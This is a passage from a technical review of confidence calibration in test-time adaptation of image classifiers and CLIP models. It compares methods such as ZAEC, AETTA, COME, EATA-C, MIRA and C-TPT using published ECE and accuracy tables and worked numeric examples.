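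| TPS | ImageNet and ten others | 24.3 | 20.2 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| TDA | ImageNet and ten others | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| DPE | ImageNet and ten others | 17.2 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| DLAE | ImageNet and ten others | 13.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

ZAEC had the lowest average ECE in every row. SaLS left much larger errors, probably because it uses only two of the logits and ignores how the probability is spread over the other classes. ZAEC removes most of the calibration error that adaptation adds and keeps the gain in accuracy, but it brought the average ECE below that of unadapted CLIP in only one of the ten rows.

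Two further experiments varied the rule. In the first, ZAEC also lowered the entropy of predictions that had become less certain through adaptation, so that every prediction's entropy matched its original value. For TPT, average ECE on ImageNet and its four variants was 5.29% with this change, 5.16% with the one-sided rule and 11.60% without correction. Most of the benefit therefore comes from restoring lost entropy, and leaving the other predictions alone adds little. The second experiment restored only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the lost entropy. On ImageNet-V2 and the texture data set DTD, ECE fell with every increase and was lowest with full restoration. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this holds for all data sets.

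### When the original uncertainty is wrong

On Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, DPE had largely corrected CLIP's underconfidence. ZAEC fully restored the original, lower confidence, which raised ECE from 1.69% to 5.38%. This is slightly worse than the 5.07% before adaptation, because DPE had also raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the restored confidence did not reflect that improvement.

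ZAEC lowered ECE in all 62 combinations of method and data set where adaptation had raised it, but it also raised ECE in 12 of the 13 where adaptation had lowered it. Comparing the entropies of the two predictions reveals that confidence has increased, but not whether the increase was justified.

An overconfident original model causes the opposite problem. With two classes, entropy determines confidence, so ZAEC outputs the lower of the unadapted and adapted models' confidences. In the earlier three-stage example, the unadapted model in fog has a margin of 3, which gives an uncorrected confidence of 95% at an accuracy of 70%. Adaptation doubles the margin and raises accuracy to 78%. ZAEC then applies a temperature of 2, which returns confidence to 95%, still 17 points too high. The original model was overconfident by 25 points, and the 8-point improvement comes entirely from higher accuracy.

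A user could first correct the unadapted model with a temperature fitted on source data. In the example, this lowers the reference to 82% and leaves the adapted model overconfident by only 4 points. But the reference then depends on a static calibrator, which has the weaknesses already described.

A large gain in accuracy can also cancel the original overconfidence. In the main *MIRA* comparison on ImageNet-C, the unadapted ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 33% and an accuracy of 18%, and Tent raised its accuracy to 37%. If ZAEC held average confidence at 33%, the adapted model would be underconfident by about 4 points. Jiang and colleagues tested only CLIP, whose original calibration was fairly good on most of the data sets, so their results do not show how ZAEC performs on networks like this ResNet-50.

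### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A temperature for the whole stream needs less information than a confidence for each image. If the operator knew the adapted model's accuracy, they could choose the temperature at which average confidence equals it. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate this accuracy from how often different models agree. (Their work is separate from *MIRA*, whose first author is also named Kim.)

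They build on two regularities that earlier researchers observed in many collections of models. First, a model's accuracy on shifted data is often a linear function of its accuracy on source data when both are on a probit scale. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Second, when two models' rate of agreement on shifted data is plotted against their rate of agreement on source data, it often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the line can be fitted without them.

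Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the source images and 75% of the shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.55. A model with 95% accuracy on labelled source data has a probit of 1.64. The line maps this to 1.02, which corresponds to 85% accuracy on the shifted data. In practice, the line is fitted to many pairs.

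The program then searches for the temperature that makes average confidence 85%. Any error in the estimated accuracy causes an equal error in average confidence, so if the true accuracy is 80%, the model will be overconfident by 5 points. Even a perfect estimate does not bring ECE to zero, because one temperature cannot correct every confidence level at once. In the hand-worked ECE example, a temperature of about 1.45 makes average confidence match the 72% accuracy, but ECE is still 2.4%.

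Kim and colleagues tested the method on models from different stages of source training. Each cell of the table gives the ECE without correction, the ECE with the estimated temperature and, in brackets, the lowest ECE that a single temperature chosen using the labels could reach.

| Model | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.5 → 9.7 (3.4) | 15.3 → 15.8 (3.1) | 15.0 → 7.9 (1.8) |
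| New normalization statistics only | 8.0 → 2.7 (2.5) | 9.6 → 2.9 (2.4) | 3.2 → 2.0 (1.7) |
| Tent | 7.8 → 3.1 (2.8) | 13.4 → 2.1 (2.1) | 7.4 → 4.6 (2.9) |
| ETA | 7.7 → 3.1 (2.7) | 15.7 → 4.9 (4.5) | 12.8 → 8.2 (7.4) |

For adapted models, the estimated temperature was close to the best one. It worked much less well for unadapted models, and on CIFAR-100-C it slightly worsened their calibration. For ETA on ImageNet-C, even the best temperature left an ECE of 7.4%, so a better accuracy estimate could hardly have helped.

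The uncorrected figures also separate the effect of Tent's new normalization statistics from that of its entropy step, which the *MIRA* comparison could not do. On ImageNet-C, the statistics alone cut ECE from 15.0% to 3.2%, but adding the entropy step raised it to 7.4%. On CIFAR-100-C, the statistics lowered ECE by nearly 6 points, and the entropy step reversed almost 4 of them. On CIFAR-10-C, the entropy step made hardly any difference. These results support the earlier conjecture that Tent's improvements in calibration come largely from the statistics.

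### When the linear relation breaks

Surprisingly, the method works better on adapted models. For networks of different designs tested on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the linear fit before adaptation had an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.18 for agreement and 0.39 for accuracy. After adaptation with Tent, both were close to 1. Kim, Sun and colleagues offer an explanation in a follow-up presented at NeurIPS 2024, *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*.

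The analysis builds on an earlier theorem about linear classifiers for two classes with normally distributed features. Suppose a shift multiplies the class means by α and the standard deviations by γ, but leaves the direction of the means and the shape of the spread unchanged. On the probit scale, the shift then multiplies every classifier's accuracy by α/γ, so all classifiers lie on one line when accuracy after the shift is plotted against accuracy before it. With α/γ = 0.75, for example, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 89% and one with 90% falls to 83%. If the shift also changes the direction of the means, it can hurt some classifiers more than others, and they may not lie on a line.

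Adaptation brings deep networks closer to this simple case. In the last layer before the classifier, the cosine similarity between the class means of clean and noisy images rose from 0.69 before adaptation to 0.99 after Tent (1 means the same direction). The similarity of the spreads rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The theorem predicted a slope of 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.78. The theorem covers only accuracy. Kim and colleagues observed that agreement follows the same line but did not prove it.

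They found a similar improvement on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, where the R² for agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97. The relation was weaker or absent in several other cases:

- T3A, which adapts only the final classifier of networks without batch normalization, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement, probably because the features stay misaligned.
- Transformers with layer normalization, adapted with SAR, followed a line less consistently than networks with batch normalization.
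- On ImageNet-C, Tent models with very small learning rates departed from the line.
- In test-time training, models with different learning rates had a negative relation between source and shifted accuracy, so the agreement line pointed the wrong way.

Without labels, the operator can check whether agreement is linear but not whether accuracy follows the same line, and in the last of these cases accuracy did not follow it.

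The method also needs several models that all adapt to the stream, and labelled source data that must pass through every model again as the models change. In the follow-up paper, one network adapted with different settings can replace the separately trained networks, and 5% of the source data gave almost the same accuracy estimates as all of it. But many deployed systems keep no source data. The 2023 experiments also chose the temperature from the average over a whole test set. An operator of a live system would have to use a recent window of the stream instead, and the estimate could lag if conditions change quickly.

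### Disagreement within one model

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted model's error rate without source data or a second model. It runs each batch through the adapted model ten more times with random units switched off (dropout) and counts how often the resulting predictions differ from the normal one. Under suitable assumptions, this disagreement rate equals the error rate.

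Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 60% of the passes predict "pedestrian" and 40% "cyclist", and that 60% of these images do show pedestrians and 40% cyclists. A random pass is then wrong 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and two random passes disagree equally often. But the disagreement rate matches the error rate only because the passes are already calibrated. An overconfident model's passes agree too often, so its estimated error is too low.

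Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement by a factor that grows as the predictions become concentrated on a few classes:

estimated error = (E / E_max)^(−3) × disagreement

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its highest possible value. If the predictions cover all classes equally, the factor is 1. If E is half its maximum, the factor is 8, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%. The exponent of 3 is a setting the researchers chose. The correction would also lower the estimated accuracy when a few classes really do dominate, as on a motorway where nearly every image shows a car.

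Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on a ResNet-18 with six adaptation methods. When Tent failed on a changing stream of CIFAR-100-C images, AETTA's estimates of batch accuracy were off by 5.9 points on average. The model's average confidence, even after temperature scaling, was off by 58.3 points. AETTA's errors were much larger for EATA on single CIFAR-100-C corruptions (20.2 points) and for SoTTA on ImageNet-C (17 to 19 points).

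An estimate of batch accuracy could supply the target for Kim and colleagues' temperature rule, though it doesn't identify which images are doubtful. Lee and colleagues instead used such an estimate to decide when to restore the source model. They restored it when the last five estimates were lower than the previous five, or when estimated accuracy fell below a threshold such as 20%. These resets raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 for a system given the times when the corruption changed. The gains came mostly from Tent and EATA, which had failed. Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which were still working, because resets discarded useful adaptation.

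In 2025, Nam and colleagues criticised AETTA for relying on dropout, which can switch off units that carry the content of an image. In their benchmark, SICL's average error was about half that of Monte Carlo dropout. They did not include AETTA, so their comparison tests dropout as a source of confidence but not AETTA's correction for collapse.

### Averaging over altered images

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), make four extra versions of each image with random flips, small rotations, zooms, distortions and changes of brightness. The model computes logits for the original and the four altered versions. An ordinary calibrator, fitted beforehand on labelled source data, then converts the average logits into a confidence.

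Averaging lowers confidence when the versions disagree. If a two-class model gives the original a margin of 4 and the altered versions margins of 4, 4, 0 and −2, the average margin is 2, and confidence before calibration drops from 98% to 88%. When all five versions have the same margin, averaging changes neither the confidence nor the prediction. Unlike SICL and ZAEC, the method can also change the predicted class.

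Hekler and colleagues applied test-time augmentation to fixed models, including classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. They trained these classifiers on images from Austria, Australia and Spain, and tested them on images from New York and Sydney as well. They report that augmentation consistently improved calibration under shift. On skin images like those in training, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and improved NLL, but ECE with temperature scaling rose from 2.7% to 3.3%. One possible reason is that they had fitted the temperature to single images, and averaging then lowered confidence a second time.

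Neither Nam and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues include this method as a baseline. On an adapting model, it would still have the main weakness of a static calibrator, because its last step uses a relation learned from the source model.

### What each method assumes in place of labels

Some assumption about the unseen labels is unavoidable, and the five methods make different ones.

| Method | What it produces | What it needs besides the stream | Assumption in place of labels |
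|---|---|---|---|
| SICL | Confidence for each image | 40 extra partial passes | Correct predictions survive changes of style but not of content |
| ZAEC | Temperature for each image | The unadapted model's prediction | The original uncertainty was about right |
| Agreement between models | One temperature | Several adapting models and labelled source data | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |
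| AETTA | Accuracy of each batch | Ten extra passes | Dropout passes disagree as often as the model is wrong, after a correction for skewed predictions |
| Averaging over altered images | Confidence for each image | Four extra passes and a calibrator fitted on labelled source data | The calibrator's relation between averaged logits and accuracy still holds |

The published ECE values cannot be used to rank these methods because the tests differed. Nam and colleagues tested SICL on corrupted images and averaged ECE over batches, while Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC on CLIP and computed ECE over whole data sets.

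Because their assumptions differ, these methods handle a consistent mistake differently. Suppose an adapted model confidently labels cyclists in fog as pedestrians, even when the image's style changes or some of the model's units are switched off. SICL and the averaging method would leave its confidence high, and AETTA would count few errors unless "pedestrian" dominated the batch. If the other models had learned the same mistake from the stream, their predictions would match, and the accuracy estimated from agreement could be too high. ZAEC would lower the confidence if the unadapted model had low confidence on these images, but would change nothing if that model had labeled them as pedestrians with equal confidence.

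## Can the adaptation objective itself keep confidence in check?

The corrections described so far adjust only the confidence that the adapted model reports. Other methods change the adaptation itself so that it adds less unjustified confidence. Several of them both lower calibration error and raise accuracy. Because none of them uses labels, each needs its own assumption about which predictions deserve more confidence.

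### An explicit option to be uncertain

COME, short for "conservatively minimizing entropy", lets a model leave part of its belief unassigned. Zhang and colleagues treat the exponential of each logit as evidence for that class. With K classes and logits z, they define

- S = Σ e^(z_k), the total evidence
- b_k = (e^(z_k) − 1) / S, the belief in class k
- u = K / S, the uncertainty

These quantities add up to 1. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.575, 0.155 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.270. The model still reports the ordinary softmax probabilities, so its confidence stays at 66.5%. Only the loss is different. Instead of the entropy of the class probabilities, COME minimizes

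−Σ b_k log b_k − u log u

A model can lower this loss by moving belief to one class or to u. But a pre-trained model usually gives its top class more belief than it leaves unassigned, so minimizing the loss would mostly raise that belief further. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a constraint that keeps u close to the source model's value. In practice, they treat the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) as a constant when they compute the gradient, so the gradient reflects changes in the vector's direction but not in its length.

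Fixing the length of the logit vector limits confidence. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 have a length of 2.24, and no three logits of that length can give more than 88.6% confidence. But COME doesn't fix the length at its source value. All images share the adapted parameters, so an update can still lengthen the logits, and the next batch starts from the new length.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a ViT, COME raised Tent's average accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2%. Nearly two thirds of this gain came from snow and frost, where ordinary Tent had largely failed. On snow, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 58.7%. The constraint alone produced 8.1 of the 8.4 points, and the new loss without the constraint gave no improvement. Adding the new loss to the constraint did help in the worst case, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 51.7%.

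The evidence on confidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measure the false positive rate, the share of correct predictions that a system would flag as doubtful with a threshold that catches 95% of errors. COME lowered Tent's rate from 70.1% to 66.5%, but the unadapted model's rate was 67.5%. The rate also depends only on how confidence ranks the predictions, so a model could have a low rate and still be overconfident by 20 points.

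Another weakness is that u depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 3 to every logit in the example cuts u from 27% to 1.3% but leaves all the class probabilities unchanged. The usual softmax training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the overall level.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on confidence, but their proof replaces S with its logarithm in the definition of u. If u keeps its source value in the example, the published bound is 99.997%, which barely restricts confidence. The definition of u gives a tighter limit. When no logit is negative, each of the other classes contributes at least 1 to S, so confidence cannot exceed 1 − (K − 1)u/K, or 82% here. This limit also requires u to stay at its source value, which the practical version of COME does not guarantee.

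### Consistency instead of certainty

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, extend EATA with a loss that rewards agreement. Their method, EATA-C, runs each selected image through the full network and through a sub-network that skips some layers at random. It then trains the sub-network to move towards a mixture of the two predictions:

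mixture = (full + (1 − p) × sub) / (2 − p)

Suppose the full network gives "pedestrian" 90%, the sub-network gives it 60%, and the constant p is 0.2. The mixture gives it 77%, so the update raises the sub-network's confidence towards 77%. If both networks give 60%, the mixture is also 60%, so the consistency loss is zero and leaves the prediction unchanged. Entropy minimization would push the same prediction towards 100%.

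EATA-C also keeps an entropy term but reverses its sign for doubtful images. The term lowers the sub-network's entropy when the sub-network and the full network predict the same class, and raises it when they disagree. The two networks share parameters, so these updates also change the full network, which makes the final prediction.

Tan and colleagues compared methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They reset the model after every corruption for Tent and after every image for MEMO, which minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of one image. They ran the other adapting methods through all the corruptions without resetting the model. The table shows averages in per cent.

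| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT | ECE, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| New normalization statistics only | 33.7 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 8.8 |
| MEMO | 23.1 | 19.5 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| CoTTA | 38.8 | 29.3 | 50.5 | 27.6 |
| SAR | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 5.1 |

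EATA-C had the best accuracy on both networks and cut EATA's calibration error by well over half. On the ResNet-50, however, new normalization statistics alone gave a lower ECE, 2.7%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, the two methods had nearly the same ECE (13.3% for EATA-C and 13.4% for new statistics alone), but EATA-C was more accurate, at 47.1% compared with 40.4%. On these two tests, the updates made the ResNet-50 more accurate, but its calibration would have been nearly the same or better without them.

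A separate experiment on the ViT tested the two parts alone and together, restarting the model before every corruption. The consistency loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and 3.3% ECE. The two-way entropy term alone gave 53.4% accuracy and 4.1% ECE. Tent, which always lowers entropy, had about the same accuracy as the entropy term but an ECE of 8.8%. The learning rates may have differed, but the comparison suggests that raising entropy where the two networks disagree removes much of Tent's overconfidence. The consistency loss supplied nearly all the extra accuracy. Together, the two parts brought ECE down to 2.5%.

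Adding EATA's image selection to that combination raised ECE to 3.4%, although it cut backward passes by about a third. The selection drops images whose predictions have high entropy, which probably include many on which the entropy term would have lowered confidence.

Like other tests of agreement, consistency misses any mistake that both networks make, and the entropy term then strengthens that mistake. The method also needs a network that still works when it skips layers. Tan and colleagues used models trained with random layer skipping, so their results may not carry over to models trained without it.

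### Softer training targets

Amin and Kim (2025), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, train the model on its own predictions but first lower the confidence of those predictions. An earlier version, *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2024), describes the procedure, which starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's prediction for each image, softened by a temperature, becomes the student's target.

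The temperature depends on how the entropy of the prediction in bits, H, compares with its average on the training data, H₀, and on how the length of the logit vector, ‖z‖, compares with its median on the training data, κ. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half.

- t = T_min + (T_max − T_min) × sigmoid(H − H₀) / H_max
- τ = t × [1 + 0.6 × (1 − sigmoid(‖z‖ / κ))]

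H_max is the largest possible entropy, T_min is 1.2 and T_max is 5. An image therefore gets a softer target if its entropy is unusually high or its logit vector is unusually short. The length matters because entropy can be low even when all the logits are small. In Amin and Kim's example, the logits 0.92 and 0.0002 have lower entropy than 6.1 and 6.5, but they are so small that the image hardly resembles either class.

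On Home Office, an image dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes, this procedure cut ECE from 31.3% to 11.1% on artworks, from 28.2% to 7.2% on clip art and from 19.4% to 6.0% on product pictures. Tent slightly raised ECE on all three. The 2025 paper claims the best ECE and NLL among the methods it compares, with about equal accuracy. The earlier version made a stronger claim about accuracy, reporting the largest gains on most of the shifts.

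The temperature cannot fall below 1.2, so every target is softer than the teacher's own prediction. With 65 classes, an image whose entropy and logit length are typical of the training data gets a temperature of 1.76. If the entropy is 2 bits higher and the logit length is halved, the temperature rises only to 2.15, so most of the softening is the same for every image. This improves calibration when a model is overconfident but would worsen it when a model is underconfident. On Home Office's real-world photographs, ECE rose from 0.24% before adaptation to 0.72% after.

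The procedure also applies the batch's average temperature to the student's predictions at the end, so part of the improvement may come from this correction and not from what the student learned. The operator must save H₀ and κ before deployment, which is easy for a developer but not for someone who has only the finished model.

An earlier alternative replaced entropy minimization with comparisons between images. AdaContrast, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, first gives each image a provisional label. To do so, it averages the predictions for the most similar recent images and takes the most probable class. It then adds three losses with equal weights:

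- a classification loss, which trains the model to predict the provisional label on a strongly altered copy of the image
- a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of two altered copies of an image together and pushes them away from images with other provisional labels
- a diversity loss, which discourages the model from predicting only a few classes

AdaContrast reached 86.8% average accuracy, 3.8 points above the previous best, on VisDA-C, a benchmark where models train on computer-generated images and are tested on real ones. The paper also claims better calibration than methods based on entropy minimization, but the losses only partly support this. The contrastive loss acts on features and does not directly reward confidence. The classification loss, however, treats the provisional label as certain, so it keeps raising that label's probability towards 100% even when the label is wrong.

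Entropy matching, a method that places bets to detect when entropies depart from their source distribution, offers yet another alternative to minimizing entropy.

### Giving unstable predictions less weight

MIRA, the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps entropy minimization but reduces the influence of fragile predictions. It tests fragility by adding small random changes to the last layer, which turns image features into logits. For each batch of 64 images, it works as follows:

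1. The network computes the features of every image once and stores them.
2. MIRA makes 300 randomly changed copies of the last layer at each of 16 sizes of change, from 0.00001 to 5, and applies them to the stored features.
3. For each image and size, it computes the entropy of the average prediction (HE) and the average entropy of the individual predictions (EH). The difference, HE − EH, is the mutual information, which measures how much the copies disagree.
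4. It chooses the smallest size at which mutual information, averaged over the batch, has risen by 3% of its observed range and at least 90% of the copies' predictions match the class of the average prediction. If no size meets both conditions, it ignores the second.
5. It draws new copies at the chosen size. Each image gets a weight that falls with its mutual information and rises with its confidence.
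6. It takes one step to lower the weighted sum of HE and EH. This step changes the normalization parameters but not the last layer.

Suppose two copies of the last layer both give an image 70% for "pedestrian" and 30% for "cyclist". The entropy of the average prediction (HE) and the average of the two copies' entropies (EH) are both 0.61, so the mutual information, HE minus EH, is zero. For a second image, one copy gives "pedestrian" 95% and the other gives it 45%. The average is again 70%, so HE is still 0.61, but EH is only 0.44 and the mutual information is 0.17. The second image gets about half the weight of the first, although the two average predictions are equally confident.

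This signal contains information that entropy lacks. Kim and colleagues found that among batches with similar entropy, those with higher mutual information tended to have lower accuracy.

The table shows what happened when they added MIRA to four methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50.

| Base method | Accuracy without → with MIRA | Mean confidence without → with MIRA | ECE without → with MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
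| Tent | 36.6% → 39.5% | 40.9% → 40.5% | 4.8% → 3.6% |
| EATA | 40.0% → 43.2% | 45.1% → 48.0% | 5.5% → 5.3% |
| SAR | 36.7% → 39.3% | 39.4% → 38.9% | 3.6% → 2.9% |
| ROID | 44.9% → 45.4% | 52.3% → 48.5% | 7.6% → 3.8% |

With Tent and SAR, calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed nearly the same. With ROID, accuracy hardly changed and the improvement came from lower confidence. Accuracy rose most with EATA, but confidence rose almost as much, so ECE barely changed.

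On CIFAR-100-C, MIRA lowered the ECE of all four methods by 1.3 to 2.4 points. It also lowered Tent's ECE from 11.4% to 5.3% on a ViT tested on ImageNet-C.

### What the weighting contributes

The weighting contributes very little to the improvement in calibration. Kim and colleagues added the parts of MIRA one at a time and ran each version three times with a ResNet-34.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
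|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 34.2% | 40.5% | 6.42% |
| HE only, no weights | 34.1% | 36.6% | 4.12% |
| HE + EH, no weights | 36.4% | 39.6% | 4.42% |
| HE + EH, weighted by mutual information | 36.6% | 39.7% | 4.41% |
| Full MIRA | 37.0% | 39.9% | 4.35% |

ECE fell by 2.07 points from Tent to full MIRA, and 2.00 of those points came before weighting was added. The remaining 0.07 points are less than the variation between runs. The weights contributed more to accuracy, about 0.6 of the 2.8 points gained.

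A second experiment confirms this. Kim and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, so that no version could benefit from larger steps. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE was 5.9% with Tent, 3.3% with the unweighted loss and 3.2% with full MIRA.

Most of the improvement must therefore come from the random changes to the last layer. MIRA adapts to a loss averaged over changed copies and also averages the copies' predictions to get its final ones. Averaging predictions usually lowers confidence. With HE only, accuracy was the same as Tent's within the variation between runs, but confidence was 3.9 points lower. A temperature slightly above 1 might have achieved much the same for a model that was overconfident by 6 points. The published comparisons don't separate the effects of the two kinds of averaging.

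MIRA also does little for a model that has already collapsed. On the stream where Tent ended with an ECE of 82.0%, adding MIRA lowered it to 81.3%. MIRA perturbs only the last layer, so if earlier layers have made all images look alike, every copy can predict the same wrong class. When Kim and colleagues also perturbed the two layers before the last, accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but ECE rose from 4.6% to 6.5% and the run took 57 times as long.

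The standard version needs much less computation because it reuses the stored features. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, it took 1.8 times as long as the unadapted model, compared with 1.2 times for Tent. It used 3.7 times as much memory, compared with 2.2 times for Tent, which could matter on a small device.

### Constraints on text prompts

Calibrated variants of TPT, the prompt-tuning method for vision-language models, restrict how the text features of the classes may move. C-TPT rewards dispersion, the average distance of the class features from their common centre. With a strength λ, its loss is

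loss = TPT's entropy loss − λ × dispersion

C-TPT is based on the observation that prompts with more widely spread class features tended to give better-calibrated predictions. In the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, TPT increased CLIP's average ECE, and C-TPT avoided 84% of that increase on the ten specialised data sets but only 43% on the five ImageNet sets. C-TPT also lost some of TPT's accuracy gain, keeping 1.6 of 2.0 points on the specialised sets and 2.0 of 3.0 on the ImageNet sets.

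O-TPT, a successor from 2025, replaces the dispersion term with a penalty on the cosine similarity between the text features of different classes, which pushes them towards perpendicular directions. The two goals can conflict. For example, if four classes have features of length 1, with two pointing in one direction and two in the opposite direction, the centre is at zero and dispersion reaches its maximum of 1, but the model cannot tell the classes within each pair apart. Four perpendicular features minimize the orthogonality penalty and keep every class distinct, but their dispersion is only 0.87.

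The number of classes with mutually perpendicular features cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the feature space. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 has 512-dimensional text features, so it cannot make the features of all 1,000 ImageNet classes mutually perpendicular.

Neither account explains why separating the classes should lower confidence. CLIP's margin between two classes a and b, for an image with feature v, is

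margin = v · (t_a − t_b) / temperature

where t_a and t_b are the text features. All the features have length 1, so the margin cannot exceed the distance between t_a and t_b, divided by the temperature. Moving the classes apart raises this limit. It therefore permits more confidence, not less.

The added term may help only by restraining the prompt. TPT lowers entropy by turning the class features relative to one image, and a term that depends only on the text competes for the same few parameters. If so, other restraints of the same strength should work about as well. Researchers could test this by equalizing update sizes, as Kim and colleagues did for MIRA.

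Choi and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to TPT's objective, which sharpens wrong predictions almost as much as correct ones and uses altered copies of the image instead of the original. Constraining the text features changes neither property, which could explain why C-TPT still doubled CLIP's average ECE on the ImageNet sets. Their explanation does not rule out the geometric ones, because an unsuitable objective can do less harm when a constraint limits how far it moves the features.

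### Keeping the model close to its source

If overconfidence builds up over many updates, limiting how far the model drifts should also limit overconfidence. EATA does this with an anchor to the source model. It adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = β × Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

θ_i is an adapted parameter, θ_i⁰ is its source value, ω_i is its importance, and β is the strength of the penalty. Before deployment, the source model labels a small set of unshifted images, and ω_i is the average squared derivative of the classification loss on those images with respect to that parameter. Changing a parameter is therefore penalized more if it strongly affects predictions on unshifted images. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, 300 such images were enough.

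The anchor protects accuracy over long runs. When Tent adapted to one corruption after another without being reset, its accuracy on both corrupted and clean images fell towards zero after the third corruption. EATA stayed accurate on the corrupted images and was nearly as accurate as the source model on the clean ones.

But the anchor does not protect calibration. Adding it to EATA-C's two losses left ECE almost the same (2.5% without it and 2.6% with it), and EATA itself ended with a higher ECE than the unadapted model on both networks. The anchor barely penalizes a large change in an unimportant parameter, and even small changes in many parameters can sharpen predictions.

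Resets are a more drastic way to limit drift. SAR restores the source model when it detects a failure. Zhang and colleagues turned resets off for a long run on a ViT, and accuracy fell from 50.8% under snow to 26.5% under frost, the next corruption in the stream, and then to 0.1% under fog. With COME's loss in place of entropy, SAR reached 72.2% under fog, still without resets. A better loss can prevent some of the failures that resets are meant to fix.

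Resets can't prevent overconfidence that arises within a single update. MEMO restarts from the source model for every image, but its ECE on the ViT was 35.6%, compared with 7.5% for the unadapted model. Part of MEMO's calibration error is certainly overconfidence, because underconfidence alone cannot push ECE above accuracy, and on the ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise MEMO had an ECE of 24.1% and an accuracy of 6.8%. TPT also restarts for each image and still makes CLIP overconfident.

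Partial resets did not stop calibration from getting worse either. CoTTA randomly returns about 1% of its parameters to their source values at each step. When Tan and colleagues ran it on the ResNet-50, ECE rose from 3.6% on the first corruption to 27.8% on the fourth and 35.9% on the last. The corruptions differ in difficulty, but the ViT's ECE rose similarly, from 9.0% to 31.8%. Tan and colleagues attribute these errors to overconfidence, whereas CoTTA was mostly underconfident in the CIFAR-100-C run described earlier.

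Freezing the weights prevents drift in the network and makes it easy to return to the original prediction, which ZAEC needs as its reference. However, stored information can still distort the new prediction's confidence, as it did with TDA and ECALP in the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues.

### Accuracy, calibration and unlabelled tuning

Better calibration does not always reduce accuracy. EATA-C was both more accurate and better calibrated than EATA, and MIRA improved accuracy and calibration for all four of its base methods. Evidently, Tent and similar methods can still improve in one without getting worse in the other.

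Accuracy and calibration trade off more once a method is in place. Strengthening one of MIRA's entropy terms raised both accuracy and ECE. C-TPT was better calibrated than TPT but somewhat less accurate. With a ResNet-50, the simplest method in Tan and colleagues' comparison, which only replaces the normalization statistics, had less than half the ECE of EATA-C but was 16 points less accurate. For a hospital that sends doubtful scans to a doctor, the more accurate model is probably still better, because 16 extra errors per 100 scans matter more than a gap of a few points in confidence.

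Settings are a bigger problem, because an operator has to choose them without labels. One example is MIRA's threshold for mutual information, which is 3% of the observed range by default. The table gives results for three values of this threshold, with the required agreement at 90%.

| Threshold | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | ECE, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
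| 1% | 68.6% | 6.8% | 39.6% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 68.7% | 4.5% | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 3.0% | 38.4% | 7.9% |

The threshold hardly affects accuracy, but it does affect ECE, and the best value differs between the two data sets. At a 10% threshold, the perturbations are larger and reduce confidence further. This helps on CIFAR-100-C, where the model is overconfident at the default threshold, but it leaves the model underconfident by 8 points on ImageNet-C.

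Other arbitrary choices have similar effects. When Kim and colleagues tried nine perturbation sizes instead of 16, ECE on ImageNet-C rose from 3.6% to 7.9%, because the coarser list made MIRA skip to a larger size. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change lowered ECE from 4.5% to 3.0%. In a separate CIFAR-100-C test with another network, changing the rule for scaling the perturbations lowered ECE from 3.9% to 1.5% but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

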